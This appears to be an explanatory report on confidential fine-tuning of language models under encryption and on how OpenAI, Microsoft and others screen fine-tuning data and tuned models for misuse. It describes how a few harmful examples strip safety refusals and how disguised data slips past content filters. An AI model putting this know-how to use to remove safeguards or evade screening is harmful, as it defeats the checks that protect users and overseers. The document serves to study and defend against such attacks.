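# Confidential fine-tuning and the screening of fine-tuning data for misuse

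## Fine-tuning, safety training and computing on hidden data

Confidential fine-tuning is the further training of a language model on data that the company running the training cannot read. In ordinary commercial fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples of the answers it wants, the company trains its model on them, and the customer then sends requests to the adapted model over the internet. The company can read both the examples and the requests, and it uses that access to look for misuse, because a handful of harmful examples can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Cryptography can let the company train on data without reading it, but this hides harmful examples as effectively as it hides private data such as medical records.

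The developer is the company that owns the base model, which has already gone through safety training. The customer supplies the data and wants to keep it confidential. Fine-tuning produces the tuned model, which is the base model as changed by the customer's examples.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, the weights, which turns a text into probabilities for what comes next. A fine-tuning example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer would like to see. Training changes the weights in small steps so that those answers become more probable. If θ stands for the base model's weights and Δθ for the change, the procedure looks for the Δθ that makes the following as small as possible:

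sum over all examples of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ)

An answer adds nothing to the sum if the model already gives it probability 1, and a lot if the model gives it a low probability. The sum includes only the customer's examples, so no term in it rewards the model for continuing to refuse requests it refused before.

Adjusting every weight for every customer is expensive, so services typically use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) or a similar method, which is cheaper. LoRA keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, so the tuned model uses W + AB. Training changes only these thin matrices, which together make up the adapter.

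If the matrix W has the rows (2, 0, 1), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 2), A is the column (1, 0, 2) and B is the row (0.1, 0, −0.2), then AB has the rows (0.1, 0, −0.2), (0, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0, −0.4), and W + AB has the rows (2.1, 0, 0.8), (1, 3, 0) and (0.2, 1, 1.6). Training A and B instead of W means training six numbers instead of nine, a small saving. At a more realistic size of 4,096 by 4,096, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an A with eight columns and a B with eight rows hold 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many.

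The adapter AB can stay separate from W, because adding their outputs gives the same result as adding the matrices first. For the input (1, 1, 1), W produces (3, 4, 3) and the adapter produces (−0.1, 0, −0.2). These add up to (2.9, 4, 2.8), which is also the output of the combined matrix W + AB. One party can therefore hold W while another holds the adapter, which is useful when neither wants to show its part to the other.

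### What safety training does

A model trained only on internet text will continue almost any text, including a request for malware. Developers then train it on sample conversations (instruction tuning) and on ratings of its own answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) until it answers ordinary questions and declines harmful ones. The refusals come from the same weights that later fine-tuning changes or adds an adapter to, not from a separate component that a developer could lock.

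*SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing safety defences, describes how a typical fine-tuning service works. The developer does the expensive RLHF and puts the resulting chat model online. A customer then uploads a file, and the model goes through a light second round of training on it. Nobody repeats the RLHF afterwards, so the service depends on the mostly unstated assumption that the model will still refuse harmful requests after training on the customer's file.

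### Ten examples for twenty cents

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed with a simple test that this assumption was wrong. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, through OpenAI's public service. On their own machines, they also fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a smaller model whose weights Meta had published. To measure the effect, they wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of responses that scored 5.

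| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting values differ from row to row because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training on ten examples cost less than $0.20. For Llama-2, this fine-tuning took five gradient steps, whereas the model's safety training had used thousands of examples or more. The fine-tuned models also complied with requests unlike any of the ten examples, which suggests that the fine-tuning had removed a general tendency to refuse and had taught the models little that was new.

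The lower half of the table is in some ways more awkward for a developer, because customers who train on Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of everyday questions and answers, mean no harm. Safety still fell in every case, though by less than in the upper half, and it fell further when the researchers trained Llama-2 more aggressively than Meta's guidelines advise.

Qi and colleagues then tested how well screening the data would work. Three off-the-shelf content filters caught between 4% and 17% of the 100 harmful instructions and between 17% and 27% of the harmful answers. OpenAI's own screening of fine-tuning data, as it stood in 2023, did not stop the training. GPT-4, given the same examples and a usage policy, flagged all 100. But they also built a small dataset that none of the filters, including GPT-4, flagged, and training on it weakened refusals nearly as much. They also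 noted that this kind of moderation "necessitates customer data inspection, raising privacy and IP concerns". They mentioned this only in passing, in a list of possible remedies, but it is the main objection for a customer with confidential data.

One remedy from the same list is for the developer to mix its own examples of refusals into the customer's data, which it can do without reading that data. When 100 such examples were added to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without them and 1.8% before fine-tuning.

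### Where the finding stands now

The GPT-3.5 Turbo figures are dated, but the basic effect persists in newer models, at least those with published weights. *RefusalGuard* (2026) repeats the ten-example test with LoRA on open models from Google and Alibaba. After fine-tuning, attacks on Gemma-2-2B succeeded more than 70% of the time on three sets of adversarial prompts. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights failed in much the same way, so size alone did not protect it. OpenAI deliberately tested its own open model, gpt-oss, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports a refusal rate near 0% after further training, with general ability intact.

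The evidence on benign data is less settled. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that entirely harmless examples can still damage the safety of instruction-tuned models, although some other published attacks were no longer effective on current models. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the damage to poor training settings and reports that better settings cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that some conflict between safety and new capability is unavoidable.

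These results are compatible, since careless settings can account for most of a loss while a smaller part, here 5%, remains. In a hosted service the developer chooses most of the settings, so it can use the better ones even when it cannot see the data. That helps well-meaning customers, but these results don't show whether it would stop a customer who is trying to remove the model's refusals.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a study from Canada's National Research Council, gives another reason to distrust any single number. The researchers repeatedly trained two small open models on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, saved 150 versions, and tested them with 440 unsafe requests. Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination of model and data. But the same model with the same data and settings could comply with 73% of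 the requests or 82%, depending only on the random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the order of the examples. When the researchers trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, most of the increase in harmfulness disappeared, which suggests that the content of the data was responsible rather than training itself.

Fraser and colleagues found the opposite for OpenAI's service. After tuning on the same harmless data through OpenAI's interface, GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer unsafe requests than before. They take this as a sign that OpenAI had added safeguards somewhere in the process, though they could not tell where from outside. The improvement was only partial, because the tuned model sometimes produced cruder abuse than the base model when it did comply. Still, this is the best evidence here that a developer that can see the fine-tuning process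 can contain the loss of safety caused by harmless data.

OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from active customers on 6 January 2027, though existing fine-tuned models will run until their base models are retired. Qi and colleagues did their work on this service, but the problem they found applies to any service that fine-tunes a safety-trained model on examples supplied by customers.

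### Why customers want to hide their data

The most useful fine-tuning data is often the data its owner is least free to share. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge letters would train it on old letters, which contain names and diagnoses. A law firm's best examples are its clients' files, which it has a professional duty to keep confidential. A manufacturer may want to train a model on internal manuals that may be worth more than the model. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) describes the resulting deadlock. The customer may need to keep the data even from the developer, because the data is sensitive or regulated. The developer has spent heavily on the weights and will not hand them over for the customer to fine-tune on its own systems.

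The obvious compromise is to split the model. The customer runs the first and last few layers on its own machines, the developer runs the middle, and they exchange only intermediate numbers, not readable text. Shi and colleagues found that the developer could reconstruct nearly all of the text from those numbers, with scores of 85 to 94 out of 100 for how well it matched the original. Their own designs, which blur the numbers before sending them, lowered the scores to between 24 and 47 during training and slightly reduced the model's accuracy. That may be enough protection against a casual snooper, but a hospital would hardly accept that an outsider can recover a third of a patient's letter. For such cases, cryptography offers guarantees that do not depend on how well the snooper can guess.

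### Tools for computing on hidden data

Homomorphic encryption (HE) allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it. Textbook RSA, a cipher from the 1970s, allows this for multiplication. In a small example, the user encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 3 becomes 27 and 5 becomes 26. A stranger can multiply 27 by 26 and take the remainder again to get 9. The key holder decrypts 9 by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder, which gives 15, the product of 3 and 5. The stranger did the multiplication without seeing the inputs or the answer, although a code this small is easy to break. Modern schemes also handle addition, and the two operations together are enough to approximate everything a language model does, though slowly. Only the key holder can read the result, so if the customer holds the key, a developer who computes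 a misuse score on the encrypted data cannot read the score.

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces that reveal it only together. For example, suppose the secret is 37 and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. The first server gets a random number, say 82, and the second gets 55, because 82 + 55 = 137, which leaves 37. Neither piece alone carries any information about the secret. A second secret, 25, can be split into 14 and 11. The first server adds its pieces and gets 96, the second gets 66, and 96 + 66 = 162, which leaves 62, the sum of the two secrets. The servers can do these additions without communicating. Multiplying two secrets does require them to exchange messages, and a model performs many multiplications, so network traffic becomes a large part of the overhead. If the two servers pool their pieces, the data is no longer secret.

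Secure multiparty computation (MPC) protocols let several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn only the agreed output. Secret sharing is one common way to build them. In fine-tuning, the developer might supply its model weights and the customer its training examples. The output might be a tuned model that goes to one of them or stays split between them. The parties fix the function beforehand. They could agree that it also checks the data for misuse, and that the developer learns nothing about the data except whether it passed. Without such an agreement, the protocol trains the model on any data the customer supplies.

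Every protocol of this kind depends on an assumption about how badly the parties may behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees. Shi and colleagues assume a developer of this kind, using the older term "honest-but-curious". A malicious party may deviate from the protocol, and protecting against one takes more computation. Both terms describe how a party behaves within the protocol, not the data it supplies, so a customer who follows every step but submits instructions for making weapons as training examples counts as semi-honest. Cryptographers designed these tools mostly to protect the customer from the developer, but misuse screening has to protect against the customer.

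A commitment is a short value that binds the customer to a particular dataset or model without revealing it. To make one, the customer can run the file and a random number through a hash function, which turns input of any length into a string of perhaps 32 bytes, then send the string and keep the file. The string reveals nothing useful about the file, and the customer cannot later produce a different file that matches it. This prevents a customer from showing harmless data to the checker and harmful data to the trainer, but it doesn't show that the committed file is harmless.

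A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a customer could prove that a particular classifier, run on every example in the committed file, scored each one below a given threshold. A customer whose file fails this test has practically no chance of producing a valid proof. However, proving that a program ran correctly takes far more computing time than running it, and the proof can't catch harmful examples that the classifier misses. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that toxicity detectors can filter out openly harmful examples, but harmless-looking ones that damage safety tend to get through. A file containing such examples could therefore still have a valid proof.

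### Four places to check

A developer who wants to prevent misuse can check the customer, the data, the tuned model, or how people use the model. Relying on only one of these checks is risky. Li and colleagues found that a defence built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped an attack from another stage.

A provider can check a customer's name, payment record, history with the service and perhaps a signed contract. These checks don't require seeing the training data, so they still work when it is encrypted. But they are the least precise kind of check, because a respectable customer can badly weaken a model's refusals by accident, as the Alpaca results showed.

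Data screening checks the training examples for harmful content before training begins. It is the only one of the four that can stop a harmful job before anyone pays for it. It is also the one that customers who keep their data confidential rule out by definition, unless the check can run while the data stays hidden.

Model screening tests how the tuned model behaves before anyone may use it. Fraser and colleagues reproduce the log of one of their fine-tuning jobs at OpenAI, in which the new model was finished at 14:45, then evaluated against OpenAI's usage policies, and approved for use at 14:58. Such a test needs the model's answers but not the customer's file. It catches accidental damage that no data filter would detect. But Qi and colleagues showed that a tuned model can look almost as safe as the original on an ordinary test and still behave harmfully in ways that the test questions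 do not trigger.

Monitoring later use can catch some of that, since it covers what people actually ask. It also led OpenAI to flag the Canadian researchers' account for "Political Campaigning" partway through their experiment. The cause was almost certainly their own safety test, which included ten requests for political persuasion, and they finished without those ten. The requests did fit the category, but the researchers were using them to test the model's safety. The incident also shows how much access to prompts such monitoring requires, and a hospital's prompts will contain the same kind of patient details as its training file. A developer that cannot see the training data may still be able to test the tuned model or monitor its use, depending on who holds the adapter and who can decrypt the answers.

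## What OpenAI and Microsoft check when they can read the data

OpenAI and Microsoft both fine-tune OpenAI's models for customers and can read the files that customers upload. They automatically screen those files and test the tuned models before allowing anyone to use them. Following one job through each service shows which of these checks would still work if the customer encrypted the file.

### A job at OpenAI

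The customer uploads a text file with one example per line, then picks a base model and starts the job. OpenAI's guide for customers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples, the same number Qi and colleagues used to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

OpenAI screens the training file for harmful content. When it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, it announced that it passed training data through its Moderation API and a second system built on GPT-4. The Moderation API is a free public classifier that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for every category of harm for each text. OpenAI's current guide doesn't mention this check, but customers still report a rejection message saying that the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The wording suggests that OpenAI tolerates a few violating examples and rejects a file when their number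 or share exceeds a limit, but the message doesn't state the limit.

A customer posted the event log of a 2026 job in the forum thread *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*. The service validated the file in under a second, at 23:41:36, and started training a second later. It finished the tuned model at 00:26:56 and immediately began testing it against OpenAI's usage policies. Such fast validation probably checks only the file's format, so the log probably doesn't record when the content screening happens.

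The test of the finished model covers 13 categories. Three concern hate and threatening harassment, two concern self-harm, and two concern sexual content, one of them only for content involving minors. The others are violence, instructions for illicit acts, propaganda, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, and two levels of sensitive data. OpenAI defines some categories concretely, giving "how to shoplift" as an example of an illicit request, but other definitions are nearly circular, such as "Advice or guidance that violates our policies".

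Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers in any one category fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the test used 50 prompts per category and allowed three failures in each. A model that gave four unacceptable answers about illicit acts would fail, even if its other 646 answers were fine. The failure rate across all 650 answers would be only 0.6%, which would hide the concentration of failures in one category. The guide doesn't include the real thresholds or the prompts.

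A customer whose model fails the test can see which categories it failed in, and OpenAI suggests using that information to choose additional training data. This helps an honest customer repair a file, but it would also help a dishonest one, which is a reason for OpenAI to keep the rest of the test secret.

One of the tests appears in the logs as refusals_v3 and presumably measures whether the tuned model still refuses harmful requests. In February 2026, several customers reported in *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3* that this test had stopped with an internal error after training had finished and the service had created their models. The service marked the whole job as failed after the third attempt for the customer who opened the thread. OpenAI evidently withholds a model it has been unable to test, which is cautious but means that a fault in the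 safety test also stops harmless jobs.

### A job at Microsoft

Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud platform, Azure, and checks customers' fine-tuning data itself. According to Microsoft, OpenAI has no access to customers' training data, prompts or answers.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two stages. Before training, an automated system scores the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer receives a message naming the categories. After training, a second system holds simulated conversations with the tuned model and scores its answers in the same four categories. The model fails if its rate of harmful answers exceeds an acceptable level. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails at either stage.

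Microsoft's four categories are narrower than OpenAI's 13. For example, none is specifically about fraud or malware, while OpenAI's category for illicit acts would cover instructions for both. However, Microsoft documents its file check, and OpenAI's current guide doesn't mention one.

A customer can't avoid the second stage by stopping training early. Microsoft lets customers pause a job and use the partly trained model only after that model has passed the safety evaluation. On Microsoft's serverless service, refusing to deploy a failed model is effective only because customers can't download models tuned there and use them elsewhere.

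Microsoft runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geographical area as the customer's other Azure resources. It stores no copy of the training data for the evaluation and records only whether the model can be deployed. On paper, this is close to what secure multiparty computation with a built-in misuse check would offer, since the company keeps only the verdict. But unlike with a cryptographic protocol, Microsoft's computers hold the text in readable form while they score it, so the customer has to rely on Microsoft's word and its contract that nobody looks at it.

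### What the checks have to read

| Check | OpenAI | Microsoft | What the company must be able to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| File, before use in training | Rejects a file with too many violating examples | Rejects a file with content above a set severity in four categories | The customer's examples |
| Tuned model, before deployment | Tests answers in 13 categories | Scores simulated conversations in four categories | The model's answers to the company's own prompts |

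Only the check in the first row requires reading the customer's data. If a hospital encrypted its discharge letters, the developer could still put all its test prompts to the tuned model, provided it could run the model and read the answers. The prompts are the developer's own and contain nothing about patients, but the answers might reveal patient information if the model has memorised parts of the letters.

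If the training data were encrypted, the developer could not trace a failure to its cause. When a tuned model fails Microsoft's checks, Microsoft asks the customer to review the data and resubmit the job. Microsoft could in principle help find the lines responsible when it can read the file, but the customer would have to search an encrypted file alone.

Microsoft's privacy documentation says that authorised employees may read prompts and answers flagged by its monitoring when a model is in use, but it describes no human review of training files. OpenAI's guide does not say whether staff can read a rejected file. Some customers evidently assume they can, since they post their job numbers on the forum and ask the OpenAI team to look into them.

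Encryption of stored files, which the cloud companies already offer, doesn't prevent these checks. Microsoft encrypts uploaded training data on its disks and lets customers add their own key, but the service decrypts the data to train on it. Amazon's service works the same way. In *Troubleshooting model customization issues*, AWS instructs customers who have encrypted their training files with their own key to give the fine-tuning service permission to decrypt them. With homomorphic encryption and secret sharing, by contrast, the training itself runs on the hidden data.

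### Complaints about false rejections

Customers of both companies complain in forum posts that the checks reject harmless files. Nobody else can inspect the data they describe, and customers whose jobs went through had no reason to post. The posts therefore can't show how often false rejections happen, but they give some idea of how they come about.

A customer in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* ran every example through OpenAI's public classifier, which flagged almost nothing, but OpenAI still rejected the file. This is unsurprising if OpenAI still uses a second, GPT-based system alongside the public classifier. Another customer, in *Fine-tuning blocked*, reported that OpenAI accepted a file for GPT-3.5 but rejected the same file for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models. A third, in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, described cutting a dataset from 120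 lines to 15 before OpenAI would accept it. Someone working in health care complained in *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization* that the check flagged names in the training file, which would be a serious obstacle for a customer training on patient records.

Customers also complain about the test of the finished model. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer repeated an old job with the same data, settings and random seed, but the new model failed the test the first had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, and that the customer could retry the rejected job in a day or two. This is the most credible of the cases because the reply treats the rejection as a fault in the service.

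In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, Cohen (2024) described a file of film and television dialogue that failed Microsoft's check for violence, even after he had cleaned it with OpenAI's classifier. The message didn't identify the offending lines. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) explained that her organisation was training a classifier and needed the examples that the check had flagged for violence. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on deployed models, but the approval didn't apply to the training check. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can't change the training check's thresholds, and custom filter settings don't affect them.

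The scoring in Ayala's case may have been accurate. A dataset for recognising violent text has to contain violent text, and a system that scores only the text can't take its purpose into account. In an ordinary service, a customer can ask staff to look at the examples. If the check ran on encrypted data, the developer's staff couldn't read them, so a customer with a good explanation would have to reveal the disputed lines or give up the fine-tuning job.

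### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out three stages for closing self-serve fine-tuning. OpenAI closed it to newcomers on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July it has also refused new jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will refuse them from everyone else.

On 23 October 2026 OpenAI will remove fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 nano is one of only three models that the current guide lists for supervised fine-tuning.

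*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the closure to customers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are "much better at following instructions and formats than prior models". According to OpenAI, writing a good prompt is now cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, and fewer customers need to fine-tune. The quoted passages don't mention misuse or the cost of checking for it, so they give no basis for treating the closure as a judgement on whether the screening worked.

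Microsoft kept its own fine-tuning service open for longer. It advertised that from April 2026 it would be the only company fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It promised to continue fine-tuning GPT-4o until at least the end of September 2026 and to keep fine-tuned versions running until 31 March 2027.

### Amazon, Google and Tinker

Google still offers managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models, as Sawers notes, and Amazon offers it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, the AI service of its cloud business, AWS. AWS runs automated tests on the responses of tuned models, and a job can fail because of them. Unlike Microsoft, AWS may still charge the customer for the failed job. This makes it more expensive to repeatedly probe what the tests allow, but it also penalizes honest customers whose data happens to cause a failure.

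Amazon also checks some customers. Its own Nova models have content moderation settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. An organisation can adjust these only if Amazon has approved its business use, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025). Even then, some controls stay fixed, including those that protect children and privacy. Anthropic's terms, reproduced in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. Neither check requires reading training data, so both could continue unchanged if the data were encrypted.

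Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines Lab, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models (models whose weights are public) without managing the hardware, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). The customer writes a program that calls basic operations, such as computing how a set of examples should change the weights or generating an answer from the current model. This means the customer doesn't have to hand over a complete file before training starts, so there is no obvious point for a check like Microsoft's first stage.

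Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) describes no such check. The company reserves the right "(but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' content, by automated or manual review, and it may suspend customers who break its rules. It may also let customers download the tuned weights of certain open models, after which blocking deployment on Tinker would achieve little. For the company's own models, its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids customers from disabling or removing protective measures built into the weights, which gives the company grounds to act against violators but no means of detecting them.

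The same terms forbid customers to upload health information, financial information and other sensitive categories of data, so a hospital can't use Tinker for its discharge letters under the standard terms. A confidential service would let customers like this do fine-tuning they can't do now, so it wouldn't replace any existing inspection of their data.

### How much the screening is worth

Researchers have got harmful training data past such screening, and Li and colleagues list attacks through commercial fine-tuning interfaces as a separate category. This has led to a dispute about what a developer gives up by agreeing not to read the data.

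On one view, a provider that can't read the data loses very little. A skilled and determined customer, the kind most likely to do serious harm, can already get past the file check. The check also misses ordinary datasets that weaken a model's refusals by accident, because they contain nothing to flag. A 2024 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes customisation as "fundamentally at odds" with the safeguards in the base model, which suggests that filtering the input can't fully resolve the conflict. And anyone whose file OpenAI rejects can fine-tune an open-weight model on rented hardware, where nobody checks the data. The models OpenAI still offers for fine-tuning date from April 2025, so any advantage they had over open-weight models has probably shrunk.

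Screening is useful even though it can be evaded. A screener as good as GPT-4, which caught all of Qi and colleagues' openly harmful examples, would stop anyone who uploaded a file of such examples undisguised. Evading it takes knowledge, time and perhaps several failed attempts, all under an account that the provider can suspend. Some people who would upload ten harmful examples for twenty cents will not make that effort. Screening also catches careless mistakes, such as when a company trains a customer-service model on old chat logs without noticing the abuse in them.

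The strength of this reply depends on how many would-be misusers are unskilled. Neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's documentation gives the number of jobs their checks reject, or how many of those were really harmful. But the reply only requires that some people give up when an easy method fails, while the objection requires that practically nobody does, which is a much stronger assumption. Hiding the data removes the obstacle for everyone, including people who would never have found a way around it.

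Losing the ability to screen the data matters less if the developer can still test the tuned model, because that test catches many of the same jobs later. Some protection would still be lost, because a dishonest customer now has to get past two checks with different weaknesses.

How much a developer loses by giving up the file check also depends on how good the check was. A developer using one of the ready-made filters that missed most of Qi and colleagues' harmful examples would lose little. A check by a model like GPT-4 is much more useful, but it is harder to run on encrypted data because every step of a large language model's computation would have to take place under encryption.

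## Fine-tuning under homomorphic encryption: two designs and what the developer can still check

With homomorphic encryption, a customer encrypts its training examples, keeps the only key, and sends the encrypted values (ciphertexts) to a server that trains on them. Researchers have built two systems that adapt language models this way using LoRA. One keeps the adapter on the developer's server, and the other leaves it with the customer. Where the adapter is kept determines which safeguards the developer could still use and whether the design would work for a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps secret.

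### Training on the developer's server

*Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) puts nearly all the computation on the server. The customer converts its text into embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent word fragments inside the model, then encrypts and uploads them. The server keeps the base weights unencrypted. It runs the encrypted examples through the model, computes the errors and corrections, and produces an adapter that exists only as ciphertext. To get a prediction, the customer uploads an encrypted input. The server applies the base weights and the encrypted adapter, and the customer decrypts the result.

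The encryption scheme, CKKS, works on long lists of approximate real numbers, and two of its limitations slow the computation. A ciphertext can go through only a few multiplications in a row, nine in this system, before the server has to refresh it. This refresh, called bootstrapping, takes 60 milliseconds or more, compared with 0.6 for a multiplication. The scheme also can't divide or find the largest of several numbers, so the server has to approximate these steps with additions and multiplications.

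LoRA is even more useful under encryption than in ordinary fine-tuning. In the researchers' test, multiplying two encrypted matrices took 1.26 seconds, but only 0.28 seconds if one of them was unencrypted. If training changed all of a weight matrix W, the changes would depend on the customer's data and would have to stay encrypted, so the server would need a slow multiplication for every large matrix. LoRA leaves W unchanged and unencrypted, so the server needs the slow multiplication only for the thin matrices A and B, which have two columns and two rows respectively. LoRA also reduces the number of ciphertexts the server has to update in each training step from 368 to 15.

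The other change is to attention, the part of the model that controls how much each word's representation draws on every other word. For words i and j, the model compares a query vector Q_i with a key vector K_j. Standard attention passes the resulting scores through the softmax function, which takes exponentials and divides each by their total, usually after subtracting the largest score to keep the numbers manageable. Rho and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian kernel:

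S_ij = exp(−‖Q_i − K_j‖² / (2√n))

Here n is the length of the model's internal vectors. The score is 1 when the two vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The formula divides only by a constant and doesn't require finding a maximum. Its exponent is never positive, so the exponential never exceeds 1, and the server can approximate exp(x) by (1 + x/2^k)^(2^k), which needs k squarings. For x = −1, three squarings give 0.344 and ten give 0.3677, while the true value is 0.3679. In the researchers' test, the kernel took 1.44 seconds and softmax took 8.99 seconds.

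With both changes, one training step on a text of 128 tokens (word fragments) took 61 seconds on one GPU. Encrypted training of all the weights with softmax took 424 seconds, so the new method is 6.94 times as fast. LoRA alone cut the time to 77 seconds, which is most of the gain. Inference (running the finished model) became 2.3 times as fast, falling from 61.8 to 26.5 seconds. Both speedups compare one encrypted method with another, so neither measures the slowdown relative to ordinary training.

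The model in these tests is tiny, with two layers and a design based on BERT, an older type of language model that classifies text but doesn't write it. The researchers trained it on six tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether a film review is positive. With eight GPUs, one pass through the training data took 7.1 hours for the paraphrase task and 202 hours for the slowest task, deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

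The encrypted model's average score was 0.662, compared with 0.707 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. The kernel did not lower the average, and about two-thirds of the drop appeared when the researchers switched to LoRA, before any encryption. The score fell steeply on one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, from 0.269 to 0.158. The unencrypted scores are the best of ten runs, which makes encryption look somewhat worse than it is.

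### Leaving the adapter with the customer

In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) at Zama, an encryption company, have the customer compute the functions that are awkward to compute under encryption. Their design assumes a base model with public weights. The server operator need not be the model's developer, but it is the company that would check the data if the data were not encrypted.

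At each layer, the customer encrypts the current intermediate numbers x and sends them to the server. The server multiplies them by W and returns the result, still encrypted. The customer decrypts Wx, adds the adapter's contribution, applies any non-linear function such as softmax, and encrypts the numbers again for the next layer. With the small matrices from the introduction, the server would return an encrypted (3, 4, 3), and the customer would add (−0.1, 0, −0.2) from its own adapter. A similar exchange runs backwards through the model to find the corrections. The customer then updates the adapter on its own machine and never sends it to the server, even in encrypted form.

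Each ciphertext passes through only one matrix multiplication before the customer decrypts it, so the server doesn't need bootstrapping. But the customer has to stay online and exchange messages with the server at every layer. The customer does very little of the arithmetic, which is the purpose of the design. Frery and colleagues intend it for organisations that can't afford a GPU with more than 24 gigabytes of memory, or that lack the staff to run one.

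The researchers tested the protocol on Llama-3.2-1B, a text-generating model from Meta with about a billion weights. One training step on a single 16-token sequence took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop GPU, or about 216 seconds per token. They expect the time to fall roughly in proportion to the number of servers.

At that speed, the 2,500 steps they used to test accuracy would have taken 100 days, even with sequences of only 16 tokens. They therefore ran the accuracy test without encryption, but with the 8-bit rounding that the encrypted version requires. They measured perplexity on mathematical word problems. Perplexity is 1 for a model that predicts every token with certainty and higher for worse models. The best rounding method reached 1.2391, almost the same as the 1.2381 without rounding, while the crudest gave 33.4. They compared encrypted and unencrypted training directly for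 only five steps, and the errors were almost identical. That is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but five steps are too few to tell whether small errors build up over a long run.

Slow encrypted training does little to prevent misuse, because harmful fine-tuning needs little data. Qi and colleagues' ten-example test on Llama-2 took five gradient steps. If each example had 100 tokens and every step used all ten, the job would process 5,000 tokens and take 12.5 days at Frery and colleagues' speed, or less with more servers. An honest customer with 10,000 examples of the same length would wait nearly seven years for a single pass.

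### Systems from 2026

Later work has made encrypted training faster but has not scaled it up much. In *FELID*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept Rho and colleagues' model design and improved the encrypted arithmetic, partly by packing several examples into each ciphertext. They report an eightfold speedup on an H200, a data-centre GPU. A batch of 16 examples took 650 seconds, compared with 5,238 seconds for their own re-implementation of the earlier method.

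The gain is smaller when measured against the original system. The new time works out to 41 seconds per example, compared with the 61 seconds that Rho and colleagues reported on a consumer GPU with a faster proprietary encryption library. Bootstrapping still takes about 60% of the new time, and the model still has only two layers. Zhang and colleagues also had to train their models further after replacing softmax. A developer using this method on an existing chat model would probably have to do the same, and then check that the model still refuses the requests it refused before.

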